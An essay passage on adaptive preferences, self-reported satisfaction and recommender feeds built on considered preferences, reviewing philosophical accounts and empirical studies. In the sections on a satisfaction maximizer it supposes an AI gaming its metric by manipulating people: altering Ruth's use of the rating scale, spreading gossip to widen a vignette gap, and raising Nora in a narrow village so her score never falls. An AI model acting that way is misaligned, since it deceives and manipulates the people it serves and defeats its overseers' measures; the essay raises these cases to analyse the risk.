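L. W. Sumner, in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), identifies well-being with authentic happiness, which is satisfaction with one's life that is informed and autonomous. Satisfaction is informed if it doesn't depend on ignorance or error about one's circumstances. This demands much less than the full-information theories, because only facts that would change the person's response matter. If a woman discovers that her partner deceived her for years, Sumner would let her decide whether her happiness in those years was worthless or whether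 she enjoyed them and has no regrets. Satisfaction is autonomous if people judge their lives by their own standards rather than ones instilled by indoctrination or oppression. Sumner presumes that people's reports are authentic until there is reason to doubt them.

Donald Bruckner defends many adaptive preferences as fully rational. People constantly adjust their wants to their options. A dancer with a bad knee may come to love choreography, for example, and nobody tells her she should keep longing to perform. Bruckner starts from the presumption that a preference, whatever its origin, gives its holder some reason to act on it. For him, a good adaptive preference is one the person endorses on reflection. He concedes that this test needs more work, since requiring only a moment's casual thought is too weak and requiring full information is too strong.

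*Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (Dorsey, 2018) takes no position on whether the standard examples of adaptive preferences are problematic, but argues that if they are, it can't be because they are adaptive. Two women might each want only one bowl of rice a day, one because she has never had more and the other because of a fashionable diet. Both will become malnourished. If malnutrition is what makes the poor woman's preference a bad guide to her good, the dieter's preference is just as bad a guide, and how the poor woman came to have hers is irrelevant. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2021) disagrees and offers a psychological account, noting that philosophers have proposed many explanations of what is wrong with adaptive preferences without agreeing on one.

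Serene Khader warns against treating deprived people as if they had no real wants. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she considers women who eat less so that their husbands and sons can eat more. Such a woman may know she is hungry and want more food. She could be accepting a bad bargain to keep the peace in a household she can't easily leave. Even when a preference has adapted, it is usually one among many, and the rest of her judgment may be excellent. Khader reserves the term "adaptive preferences" for those that conflict with basic flourishing, that formed under bad conditions, and that people would probably give up under better ones. She wants aid workers to discuss such preferences with the people who hold them before trying to change anything.

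Applied to the three people, the accounts give different verdicts.

| Account | Thomas, the monk | Meena, denied schooling | Nora, born in the village |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elster | Counts, since he set out to want less | Suspect, since her wish for school faded behind her back | Suspect, unless she is really free to live elsewhere |
| Nussbaum | No objection while he can still leave | Her life lacks something whatever she feels | Her life lacks something if she has no say over how the village works |
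| Sumner | Counts if he understood what he was giving up | Depends on whether she would feel the same if she knew what reading offers, and on whose standards she is using | Doesn't count if learning about the chess would change her answer |
| Bruckner | Counts if he endorses his wants on reflection | Counts if she does | Counts if she does |
| Dorsey | His choosing it isn't what makes it good | Her adapting to it isn't what makes it bad | Her upbringing isn't what makes it bad |
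| Khader | No reason for concern if he is flourishing | Ask her, since she may be making the best of a bad bargain | No reason for concern unless basic goods are missing |

Almost everyone agrees that Thomas is not badly off, so his case is little help in choosing between the accounts. It does count against any simple rule that people who live with very little must be badly off.

Nora's case is harder for Sumner than the table suggests. If she learned that the AI arranges her chess victories and still rated her life at 8, her satisfaction would be informed about the chess. It is much less clear that it would be autonomous, because simulated neighbours taught her most of what she believes about a good life. But parents and teachers taught Thomas most of what he believes too. Sumner needs some way to tell an upbringing that gives people standards of their own from one that doesn't, and Nora's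 could seem loving and open-minded to her.

Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person from the perspective of one time in her life and unobjectionable from another, because some experiences change people deeply. Meena, for example, lost something she badly wanted when she was nine, but at forty-five she has children, friends and skills that she would not have had if she had stayed at school, and she values them by standards she acquired along the way. Terlazzo's view seems right, and it allows someone to insist that Meena's granddaughter go to school without telling Meena that her own life was a mistake.

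### Whose satisfaction gets discounted

Many disabled people have heard that their satisfaction doesn't count, and they have good reason to resent it. In *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009), the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects to explaining away what they say about their lives. If a blind woman says she is glad to be blind, sighted people often assume that she has learned to live with a misfortune. They would not say this about a gay man who was glad to be gay, even though prejudice restricts his options as well. They treat the two cases differently because they have already decided that blindness is bad for people. Her testimony was supposed to be evidence on that question, so they can't dismiss it by assuming the answer.

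The objection is strong, but Meena's parents could use it too. They could reply that outsiders call her contentment adaptive only because those outsiders have already decided that girls need school. Asking people who have known both conditions would help settle the disagreement. Adults who become blind can say what they lost and what they didn't, and women who learn to read at fifty can say whether they had been missing anything. This doesn't help with people who have known only one condition, such as a woman blind from birth, or Nora.

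A designer can go wrong by trusting people's reports of satisfaction too much or too little. An AI that takes every report at face value has no reason to teach Meena to read. One that discounts reports from people with few options could override a disabled inhabitant who is happy with her body, and count her protests as evidence that it was right about her.

### Reported illness in Kerala and Bihar

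Sen's best-known evidence concerns health. Sen (2002), in *Health*, contrasts the "internal" view of illness, based on what patients perceive, with the "external" view, based on what doctors observe. The Indian state of Kerala had nearly universal literacy among the young and a life expectancy of about 74 years, but also the highest rate of self-reported illness in India. Bihar, with much shorter lives and far worse schools and clinics, had one of the lowest. Sen argues that people who have seldom seen a doctor or known good health regard treatable ailments as a normal part of life. An AI told to minimize reported illness would therefore favor conditions like Bihar's over Kerala's.

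Part of this gap has less troubling explanations. Kerala has an older population, and its doctors diagnose conditions that would be missed in Bihar. Good treatment also keeps people alive with chronic diseases that they then report.

In *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?* (2009), Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues tested Sen's idea on individuals, using three national surveys conducted between 1995 and 2004. Indians with no education reported more illness than the best educated on all four measures, the opposite of what we would expect if deprivation stopped people noticing illness. Chen and Mahal reached a compatible result in *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly*, using a survey that included about 34,000 people aged 60 or over. They compared how people with the same disabilities, chronic diseases and hospital stays rated their health.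 Ratings differed by region, especially among women, but within a region there was little sign that they differed by education or gender.

These results suggest that the contrast between Kerala and Bihar has more to do with local language, custom and medical care than with how deprived each person is. They don't fully rule out Sen's worry. *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* cites Indian surveys in which wealthier people report more illness, although poorer people die younger. Wealth may affect these reports differently than education does, since a woman who can't afford to miss a day's work has a reason not to think of herself as ill. All of this evidence also concerns illness, and people who are wrong about their blood pressure could still be right about whether they are satisfied with their lives.

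### What happens after people become disabled

Panel studies, which question the same people every year, test adaptation more directly. The Incidental Economist's *Adaptation to disability* describes how the psychologist Richard Lucas used two of them to follow people who became disabled. He tracked 679 Germans for an average of about seven years before and seven years after their disability began, and 272 Britons for about three and a half years before and five after. Their life satisfaction fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations, with larger falls for severe disabilities, and recovered little. Changes in income and employment didn't explain the result.

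Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, analysed the same British survey and reported "considerable recovery", estimating that people regain about 30 to 50 percent of the satisfaction they lose, depending on how severe the disability is. Neither analysis found a return to the old level, and the two findings are closer than they sound. If someone's satisfaction falls from 7 to 6 and then climbs back to 6.4, the change can be reported as 40 percent adaptation or as a lasting loss of 0.6 points.

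Poole (2022) also found a substantial initial loss in later British data. Among people aged 16 to 64 between 2009 and 2018, a severe disability lowered satisfaction by about half a point on a seven-point scale in the year it began, even when the disability turned out to be short-term.

The popular belief that people get used to anything owes a lot to a 1978 study of lottery winners and people paralysed in accidents. The Association for Psychological Science's *Life’s ups and downs may stick* points out that many readers remembered that the paralysed people were above the middle of the happiness scale but forgot that they were still significantly less happy than the comparison group. On a scale from 0 to 5, the paralysed people averaged about 3.0 and the comparison group about 3.8.

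None of this contradicts Barnes. An average loss after an accident doesn't show that a particular disabled person is unhappy, or that anyone should doubt her when she says she isn't. Some of the loss may also come from inaccessible buildings and hostile employers, which a designer could change.

### Poverty starts bad and stays bad

Clark and colleagues studied whether people adapt to poverty, using a German panel of 53,867 people from 1985 to 2012. They counted people as poor if their household income, adjusted for household size, was below 60 percent of the national median. They compared each person's life satisfaction while poor with their satisfaction beforehand, which removes permanent differences in cheerfulness between people. They also adjusted for other changes, such as divorce and unemployment.

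If people adapted, the loss would shrink the longer they stayed poor. The table shows the average loss on the survey's 0-to-10 scale.

| Time since becoming poor | Everyone | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | −0.23 | −0.14 | −0.29 |
| 1–2 years | −0.25 | −0.28 | −0.23 |
| 2–3 years | −0.22 | −0.17 | −0.25 |
| 3–4 years | −0.25 | −0.28 | −0.22 |
| 4–5 years | −0.27 | −0.21 | −0.31 |
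| 5 years or more | −0.21 | −0.31 | −0.13 |

The figures for everyone barely change. The improvement among women after five years comes from those who were 60 or older when they became poor, and Clark and colleagues suspect that some were widows whose grief was fading. The later rows might also miss people who adapted quickly, if they escaped poverty quickly too. But among people who stayed poor for more than four years, the loss was 0.30 points in the first year and still 0.28 after five.

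Other economists had used the same panel to show that people adapt completely to changes in income within four years. Both results can be true, because many changes in income are increases and most are much milder than becoming poor, which cut people's real income by more than 40 percent on average.

The study is good evidence against the idea that poor people soon stop minding poverty, but weaker evidence against Sen. Measuring a fall in satisfaction requires data from before the fall, so Clark and colleagues left out of this analysis anyone who was already poor when they joined the panel. Sen was writing about people who had been deprived for a very long time, often from birth, and about a lack of food and schooling that is rare in Germany. Meena's schooling stopped when she was nine, and no panel had recorded her satisfaction before then, while Nora has no earlier period that a panel could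 have recorded.

The size of the loss from poverty should also trouble anyone who uses satisfaction to set priorities. Unemployment lowered satisfaction by about 0.68 points even after adjusting for poverty, whereas someone just below the poverty line lost only 0.14. Someone with half that income lost 0.35, about as much as people lose when they separate from a spouse. These numbers may accurately reflect how much poverty hurts, or poor Germans may rate their lives generously.

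### The same feeling with a different number

People can rate their satisfaction higher without feeling any better. Suppose Ruth answers 7 whenever her inner level of satisfaction is between 6.5 and 7.5. Researchers call these boundaries cut-points. If her neighbours keep calling ordinary days tens, her cut-points might each drop by 1. She would then answer 8 for a day she would once have called a 7, even though she feels the same.

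Her answer depends only on where H falls relative to the cut-points. Lowering every cut-point by 1 has the same effect on her answers as raising H by 1, and no amount of data from that one question can separate the two. Chen and Mahal's method can detect an uneven shift, as when people in one region call their health "good" more readily but are just as reluctant to call it "excellent". But it can't distinguish a uniform shift from a real difference in health either.

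Researchers therefore need a fixed reference point outside the answer. Chen and Mahal use medical conditions for this. The political scientist Gary King and his colleagues proposed anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of fictional people that everyone in a survey rates on the same scale. Suppose Meena and her cousin both call their health "good", then read about a woman whose knees hurt every night. If Meena calls that woman's health "good" and her cousin calls it "bad", Meena's "good" probably covers worse health than her cousin's.

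Vignettes work only if people apply the same cut-points to fictional people as to themselves. Someone might well rate an ache as mild in herself but severe in another person. It is also hard to tell from vignettes whether someone has changed how she uses the scale or changed her opinion. If Ruth rates a fictional woman's solitary evenings at 5 when she arrives and at 8 a year later, she may be using bigger numbers for everything, or she may have come to think that solitude is pleasant.

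Another method is to ask people to rate the past again. Ruth gave her arrival day a 6.5 at the time. If she now gives it an 8, her scale may have drifted, or she may remember the day as better than it felt. Researchers can also look at signs that don't depend on a rating scale, such as how well she sleeps, how often she laughs, and whether she tries to leave. None of these is conclusive alone, but a rise in satisfaction that showed up in all of them would be hard to dismiss.

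In studies of deprivation, these methods matter most when satisfaction scores recover. Clark and colleagues point out that if people report no adaptation, the question of whether it is real hardly arises. That is mostly right, but scores could still stay flat if poor people felt steadily worse while giving the same feelings higher scores.

### How a satisfaction maximizer could use both

Ruth's AI could raise her score just by changing how she uses the rating scale. Suppose the AI fills the village with people who call any day without an argument a 9. Ruth picks up the habit, and her score rises from 6.5 to 9 even though she is no more satisfied than before.

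Her operators might respond by adding a vignette about a woman who spends her evenings alone, and telling the AI to maximize the gap between Ruth's rating of her own day and her rating of the woman's. When Ruth arrives, she rates her own day 6.5 and the woman's 5, a gap of 1.5. If she later gives 9 and 7.5 only because she uses the scale differently, the gap is still 1.5, so the correction works. But the AI can widen the gap without improving Ruth's life. If it has the neighbours gossip about how wretched lonely people are, Ruth may rate the woman's day 1 while still rating her own 6.5. That gap of 5.5 is larger than the gap of 4 that would result if Ruth's own day had really improved to 9 and her rating of the woman's had stayed at 5.

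Getting Ruth used to less is a slower method, and the panel studies are somewhat reassuring about it. If people never fully adapt to losing their health, and barely adapt to losing their income, an AI that took away important parts of Ruth's life would usually lose points for years, because she would remember what she had.

Nora was born inside an AI-designed world, so she has no earlier life to compare it with. The AI can raise her in a world with one village, forty neighbours and no books about anywhere else, and her satisfaction score will never fall, because she loses nothing she has ever had. If she is content there, the AI has no reason to build her a larger world, which might give her new ambitions to satisfy. An AI that could choose who lives in its worlds would have reason to fill them with people born there. Sen's worry applies most strongly to people like Nora, and there is the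 least evidence about them, because no panel study can compare their satisfaction with an earlier life.

### What could settle the matter

An experiment could show a good deal about Meena's case. In a region where many older women never went to school, researchers could select half of 2,000 such women by lottery for a free two-year reading course and pay them for their time. The others would be offered the same course later. Before the course began and every year for a decade, researchers would record each woman's satisfaction, her feelings at random moments, her ratings of several vignettes and her medical examination results. After five years, they would ask the women who had learned to read whether they would go back to being unable to read, and what they now thought of their earlier lives.

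If nearly all of them refused to go back and said they had been missing something, while their vignette ratings stayed steady, that would strongly support Sen and Nussbaum. The support would be stronger still if they said this even though their satisfaction had fallen, because the score would then have moved in the wrong direction. If many found reading mildly useful and thought their earlier contentment had been sound, Bruckner's presumption would look much more plausible. Khader would also want to know what the women said before the lottery, since some may have wanted to read all along but seen no point in mentioning it.

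In a similar test, Nora would spend a year outside the village, with enough money and company that she wasn't merely homesick, and would learn how the village works before deciding where to live. To learn about people like her, researchers would have to offer the same test to everyone born in the village, including those who say they aren't interested.

Perfect data would not settle all of the disagreement. Suppose Meena learns to read and decides that she had been deprived for thirty-six years. She felt content for most of that time, and learning to read has changed her. No questionnaire can determine whether she judged those years better while living them or looking back. Or suppose Nora comes home after her year away, knows everything about the village, uses the scale as she always did and still rates her life at 8. Sumner could accept that her life is going well, provided that her standards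 are her own. Nussbaum could agree with Sumner on every fact about how Nora feels and what she knows, but would still consider Nora's life worse if she had no say in how the AI runs the village.

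## Does aiming at considered preferences work when it is tried?

An AI could give people like Nora and Ruth more say by letting them take time to think and then building around their considered preferences. Nobody used the feed that Milli and colleagues ranked by stated preferences, but other researchers have let people try something similar and asked what they thought of it.

### Articles people would ideally read

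Poruz Khambatta and three colleagues tested this in a preregistered experiment, reported in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They first showed 898 people 52 posts about news articles. For each post, people rated on a 100-point scale how much they actually wanted to read the article and how much they would ideally want to. The researchers then trained models on these ratings to predict both answers.

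In the main experiment, 6,488 new people said how likely they were to read or save 42 of the articles. From these answers, the models predicted which of the other ten each person would most actually want and which they would most ideally want. The researchers randomly assigned each person a recommendation, which was either one of these two articles or a randomly chosen one. People could accept the recommendation or choose to get a random article instead, but everyone ended up reading the recommended one.

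Both models picked the same article for roughly 40 percent of people. The table covers the 2,504 people for whom the models' picks differed. The last column is calculated from the published test statistics, assuming the two groups were equal in size.

| What people did or reported | Article they actually wanted | Article they ideally wanted | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the recommendation | 52% | 40% | not calculated |
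| Enjoyed reading it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 | −0.26 |
| Felt better off for reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 | +0.37 |
| Felt their time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 | +0.20 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart (out of 7) | 3.43 | 4.00 | +0.32 |
| Would use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 | +0.09 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 | +0.10 |

The ideal model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the actual model was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal. People enjoyed articles like the scandal story more, so a hedonist might well favour them. The finance tips did better on people's own judgment of how they had spent their time, though the effects are small to medium and come from reading one article.

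The comparison probably also favoured the ideal model. Among people in the first study for whom the two models would have recommended different articles, switching to the ideal model's choice lowered how much they actually wanted to read the article by only 4 points out of 100, and raised how much they ideally wanted to read it by 15. The loss was small because the models weren't very good at finding articles that tempted people. A large platform knows much more about what tempts each user, so its users would lose more by switching. It could also predict their ideals better, as Khambatta and colleagues point out.

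### Flattering ideals

People may describe ideals that make them look good, which could distort both the preferences this experiment aimed at and the reports it used to judge the results. Someone who thinks responsible adults read about pensions will say they would ideally read the finance article and may, for the same reason, say afterwards that it left them better off. Ruth's three questionnaires after a warm bath had the same weakness.

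Before reading the article, people also rated how much better off the recommendation would make them. The ideal articles led by 0.69 points then and by 0.71 points afterwards. Perhaps people can tell from a headline what will be good for them, or they may have been rating the kind of article it was, in which case reading it made little difference to their ratings.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) tried to reduce this bias by asking people to choose for somebody else. Americans aged 18 to 24 first had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to reliable sources, but hadn't reacted to them any more than to unreliable ones.

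The researchers interviewed 20 people who had reacted to low-quality news but given that kind of post at most one coin. Each person arranged 15 posts for an invented user, such as a curious but cautious 18-year-old with no firm party loyalty. The resulting feeds put trustworthy sources near the top and were less similar to an engagement ranking than random orderings were. The feeds mixed left and right about as much as the engagement ranking did, whereas Milli's re-ranking by stated preferences had mainly removed posts from the other side.

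That difference may arise because participants were choosing for someone else. Several said their invented user ought to see both sides, which doesn't show that they would want this themselves. Ruth's neighbours might similarly plan more cello practice for her than they would do themselves. Most participants were more satisfied with their own feed than with the engagement ranking, but they had just spent part of an hour building it, which may have made them like it more.

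Four of the 20 produced something close to an engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, reasoning as a company would. The other two had good considered preferences for an educational and trustworthy feed, but couldn't act on them because they didn't know which sources to trust.

Another problem is that people often can't explain what they like. In *Human bias in algorithm design*, Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) suggest that platforms combine stated preferences with behaviour and other clues, such as what people search for, rather than rely on stated preferences alone.

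### Turning answers into a feed

Nobody can rate every post in advance, so a designer has to rank posts using a few general answers. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) does this with the 19 basic values that Epstein and colleagues used in their audit of X. Users give each value a weight from −1 to 1. A language model scores every post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it supports each value. The software then multiplies each score by the user's weight for that value and ranks the posts by their totals.

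Suppose Ruth's brother gives caring a weight of 1, novelty a weight of −0.5 and everything else a weight of 0. A post about neighbours repairing a flooded house might score 5 for caring and 2 for novelty, for a total of (5 × 1) + (2 × −0.5) = 4. A stunt video that scores 0 for caring and 6 for novelty totals −3 and is ranked last.

The researchers tested whether people could recognize feeds ranked by their own values. In the first experiment, 141 users of X saw two feeds made from their own posts, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly. They identified the value-ranked feed 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In the second, 250 people set the weights themselves. Those who changed one weight recognized their feed 73 percent of the time, and those who changed several did so 62 percent of the time. Changing several is the normal case, since most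 people care about more than one thing.

For people who could adjust all 19 weights, the correlation between their order and X's was only 0.06. On the measure the researchers used, the two rankings agreed on roughly 53 percent of pairs of posts, barely more than chance. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take this to show that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. That is plausible, but X's algorithm had already selected every post in the pool, and the order within the pool is little evidence of what it left out. People in the experiments also only had to recognize their feed, so the results don't show that anyone would want to keep it.

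*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a browser extension of the same name that asks people what they want while they scroll through YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos. If someone watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, the extension may ask whether they want to avoid such clips. It also shows people summaries of what they have been watching and checks whether borderline videos fit the wishes they have expressed.

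When fewer than 6 percent of recent videos match something a person asked to see, Compass searches for such videos and plays and likes them in a background tab, so that YouTube's algorithm recommends more of them. If that doesn't work, Compass inserts videos directly into the feed. In effect, the user exploits Goodhart's law against YouTube by faking the behaviour it measures. If millions of people did this, YouTube would have good reason to detect and ignore the fake views.

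Fifteen people tried the system for ten days. Eight used Compass, and seven used a version where they had to state and update their wishes on a separate page.

| | Compass | Separate page |
|---|---|---|
| Share of videos matching what people asked to see | 49% | 20% |
| Share of watch time spent on those videos | 59% | 21% |
| Feeling of control over the feed (average rating) | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Changes to existing wishes, per person | 11.5 | 0.14 |

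Compass users also gave higher ratings for time well spent, but the difference could easily be chance in such a small group. This rating matters most for endorsement, because a feed can closely match people's requests without improving their evenings. The requests were also modest, such as Beatles history or New York restaurants, and people seldom mentioned how long they watched or whether they could stop.

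### The cost of steering

The seven people with the separate page made only one change to an existing wish between them, and one person forgot the system existed. Better controls may help. In *Pilot* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2025), ten people compared three sets of controls for a feed on the social network Bluesky. The richer sets didn't necessarily feel like more work, and people cared more about whether they could check and fix the results.

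Most feeds offer few such controls, so people have to steer them by choosing what to watch. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) calculates how far ahead someone must look for this to be worthwhile. Shirali takes the deliberate and impulsive selves from Kleinberg's model. The algorithm maximizes only viewing time, and it infers what kind of user it has from what the person agrees to watch.

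Suppose a good video is worth 10 to Ruth's brother and a tempting one is worth 8, but the tempting one keeps him watching twice as long. If he watches both, the algorithm will keep sending tempting videos. To change this, he has to refuse one, which loses him 8 now and gains him 2 on each later video. He needs four later videos to make up the loss, so he must plan at least five videos ahead, counting the one he refuses. If tempting videos were worth 9.5, he would have to plan 20 ahead. Someone less patient would do better by watching whatever comes, and would thereby serve the algorithm's goal.

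A button that says "less of this" makes steering cheaper, even if pressing it is a small nuisance. Write G for the value of a good video, T for the value of a tempting one, k for the time a good video holds him divided by the time a tempting one does, and c for the nuisance of pressing the button. He then has to look ahead by more than:

- G ÷ (G − T) videos without the button
- (G − kT + c) ÷ (G − T) videos with it

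With k = 0.5 and c = 1, the button reduces the number from 5 to 3.5. He can now watch about half of the tempting videos and still make his wishes clear by pressing the button each time.

These thresholds apply when the algorithm predicts that most users want the tempting videos. A user can steer the algorithm more easily if enough people share his tastes, so the burden falls mainly on people with unusual wishes. Shirali assumes that users know what each kind of video is worth to them and that the algorithm has an accurate model of how every type of user behaves. Real users and algorithms have less information, and no experiment has yet measured the thresholds.

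Ruth faces a similar problem with her nightly score. If she enjoyed the card games but wants more time for the cello, she can tell the AI only by rating a pleasant evening a 3. Her score would then no longer measure her satisfaction. She needs a second answer, such as "I enjoyed this and want less of it".

### Longer trials and lost clicks

The studies of considered preferences lasted from a single session to ten days, so they did not measure long-term effects. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), which proposes that people describe the purpose of a feed before using it, also leaves long-term effects on attention and mental health to future research.

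In a much larger trial, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 American election. They compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives that had different goals, including one that promoted posts showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning and another that added news from reliable sources.

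Taken together, the alternatives reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. They had no detectable effect on well-being, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The software worked only on desktop computers, so people still saw the usual feeds on their phones, which may have hidden larger effects.

Researchers chose these goals, so the trial doesn't test whether people are better off with feeds they have chosen on reflection. But it shows that a feed can be slightly better for society without its users liking it more. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. This is mildly encouraging for platforms' revenue, because it suggests that moving away from a platform's usual ranking needn't drive people off it.

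Khambatta's results suggest a larger conflict. The ideal recommendations reduced acceptance by 12 percentage points, or about 23 percent, and raised what people said they would pay by 35 cents a month. If advertising income fell in proportion to acceptance, the extra 35 cents would cover the loss only for a company that earned less than about $1.50 a month from each user's clicks. The largest platforms earn far more than that per American user. A small subscription service might gain from the switch if people actually paid what they said they would.

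### When the considered score becomes the target

Khambatta and colleagues had their models choose from ten articles, and Jahanbakhsh and colleagues showed people the top 20 of roughly 200 to 270 posts. Both studies applied very light optimization pressure. A platform chooses from millions of posts, and the people who write them learn what it rewards.

If platforms ranked articles by what people would ideally read, a publisher could retitle the paternity scandal story "What one DNA test teaches us about family law", and more people would say they ideally wanted to read it. If the headline also affects how they judge the article afterwards, some would say the article had left them better off.

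Value scores have a similar weakness, because they measure only what a post expresses. The language model can sort ordinary posts reasonably well, since its scores differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, slightly less than a single person's did. But a charity, a politician and a swindler can all learn to write posts that score 6 for caring, while a message from Ruth's brother saying that he has mended her bicycle might score 1. Even in the experiment, ranking by values brought up posts that expressed every kind of value more strongly, because posts that express no values score zero. Under more optimization pressure, Ruth's brother could ask for caring and get a feed full of posts in which people say how much they care.

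Nobody has yet tested a considered-preference score under heavy optimization, so these failures are still predictions. Being able to revise their answers gives people some protection. Ruth's brother, for example, could lower the weight on caring when he got tired of the speeches. But he can only correct failures he notices, so this wouldn't help with an article that misled him and left him feeling well informed.

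### How far these feeds are from idealized preferences

Idealized preferences assume full information, and the existing studies improve people's information only slightly.

| Study | What people decided | What they could learn first |
|---|---|---|
| Khambatta and colleagues | How much they would ideally want to read an article | What the post about it said |
| Jahanbakhsh and colleagues | How much of each value they wanted to see | How the feed changed as they moved the weights |
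| Barua and colleagues | Which kinds of video they wanted more or less of | What they had recently been watching |
| Kim and colleagues | What an invented user should see | What the 15 posts said |

None of these people learned how a feed affects its users over a year, or compared a month with the feed to a month without it. Brandt would want them to picture such facts vividly when they reach for their phones. Compass comes closest to this, because it interrupts people while they are watching. But Compass users mostly reacted to what was already on the screen, and nobody can ask for something they have never thought of. Nora would have the same trouble if the AI asked her what to add to the village.

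Considered preferences are easier to check than idealized ones, but they can still reflect mistakes that people would discover only with facts they don't have.

A longer trial could show how much those facts matter. Researchers could divide several thousand people among six groups for a year. One group would keep its ordinary feed. A second would state its ideals once, at the start, and get a feed based on them. Three more would state their ideals every month, after seeing how they had spent their time and what the feed had hidden from them. The software would follow their answers weakly in one of these groups, moderately in another and very strongly in the third. The last group would do the same monthly reflection but keep its ordinary feed, to show how much of any benefit comes from the reflection rather than the feed.

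The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024), the call for entries to the six-month trial, put the cost of testing one ranking for four months at about $50,000. Testing six groups for a year would cost about $900,000 if costs rose in proportion.

People's own ratings couldn't be the only test, because a feed could raise them by flattering people's ideals. Researchers would also track sleep, check mood at random moments, and ask friends how each person was doing. At the end, everyone would try each feed for a week, without labels, and choose one to keep. If the feed that followed people's ideals most strongly scored highest on those ideals, but most people chose the moderate one, the score would have failed as a measure of what people want when a feed is strongly optimized for it.

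People should also be able to choose no feed at all. Ruth's brother might look back over his year and decide he would rather spend his evenings writing to her. Khambatta's experiment didn't offer that option, since everyone had to read an article.
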